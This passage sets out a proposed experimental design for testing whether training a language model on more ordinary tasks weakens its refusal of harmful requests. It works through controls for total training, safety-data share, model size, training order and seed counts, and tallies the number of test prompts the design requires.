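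A test would start with nested sets of tasks, so that a model trained on 16 tasks also learns all the tasks of a model trained on four. Meng and colleagues did this in IntWorld, but they fixed the total amount of training, so models with more tasks got less practice on each one. Giving every task the same number of examples solves that problem but increases the total amount of training as tasks are added.

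Suppose each ordinary task has 19,000 examples and safety examples make up 5% of the data. Four tasks then need 76,000 ordinary examples and 4,000 safety examples, while 16 tasks need 304,000 and 16,000. The 16-task model trains for four times as long and gets four times as much safety practice, which could hide any damage from the new tasks. Controlling for this requires two additional kinds of run, and a third shows what happens if the developer adds no safety examples.

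| Run | Ordinary tasks | Examples per ordinary task | Safety examples | Total examples | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tasks, short | 4 | 19,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 | 5% |
| 16 tasks, short | 16 | 4,750 | 4,000 | 80,000 | 5% |
| 4 tasks, long | 4 | 76,000 | 16,000 | 320,000 | 5% |
| 16 tasks, long | 16 | 19,000 | 16,000 | 320,000 | 5% |
| 16 tasks, diluted safety | 16 | 19,000 | 4,000 | 308,000 | 1.3% |

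The best way to test the effect of task count is to compare a model trained on 4 tasks with one trained on 16, keeping total training the same. Both models then have the same number and share of safety examples, so if the 16-task model refuses less reliably, neither a shortage of safety examples nor longer training can be the reason. For an ordinary task such as addition, it is better to compare the short run on 4 tasks with the long run on 16, because both include 19,000 addition examples. The long run on 4 tasks would help show how much the extra training matters by itself.

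If refusal is good in the long 16-task run but poor in the diluted-safety run, the likely cause is too little training signal. This comparison is also the closest to what happens when a developer adds tasks and leaves the safety data unchanged.

To test whether limited capacity causes the loss, the researchers would repeat every run at several model sizes. If going from 4 tasks to 16 harms refusal in small models but not in large ones, limited capacity is a plausible cause. Larger models also learn more from each example, however, so the researchers should train the smallest models for longer. If refusal recovers, those models mainly needed more training. If it stays poor, they probably lack the capacity for it, like the narrow networks of Huang and colleagues.

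Testing for overwriting requires one more comparison. The researchers would use the same examples as in the long run on 16 tasks, but teach refusal first and the ordinary tasks afterwards. If refusal is worse than when the model learns everything together, the order of training caused the damage. Fraser and colleagues suggest a useful control. They found that fine-tuning Llama on its own answers caused far less damage than fine-tuning it on people's answers to the same questions, so the new content mattered more than the process of fine-tuning.

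One unusual task among the 12 new ones could still cause all the damage, so the researchers would need several nested sets with different tasks. They should also test more than two task counts, because a trend between 4 and 16 tasks may not continue to 64 if the models change their method, as Yan and colleagues' models did.

Even the basic design requires 100 models, because it has five kinds of run at four model sizes with five seeds each. Each model also needs more test prompts than a simple comparison would, because the question about capacity requires comparing four models: small and large, with few tasks and with many. If three of them fail on 2% of requests and the small model with many tasks fails on 4%, detecting the extra 2 percentage points takes about 1,900 prompts per model, without accounting for variation between seeds.

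The researchers would measure refusal both with plain requests and with requests that combine several tasks. If refusal declines only on the combined requests, a test of each behaviour alone would have missed the damage. The combined requests should use only tasks from the smallest set, because a model that never learned French might give no harmful answer to a French request it doesn't understand. For the same reason, the judges should record refusals separately from failed attempts to help.
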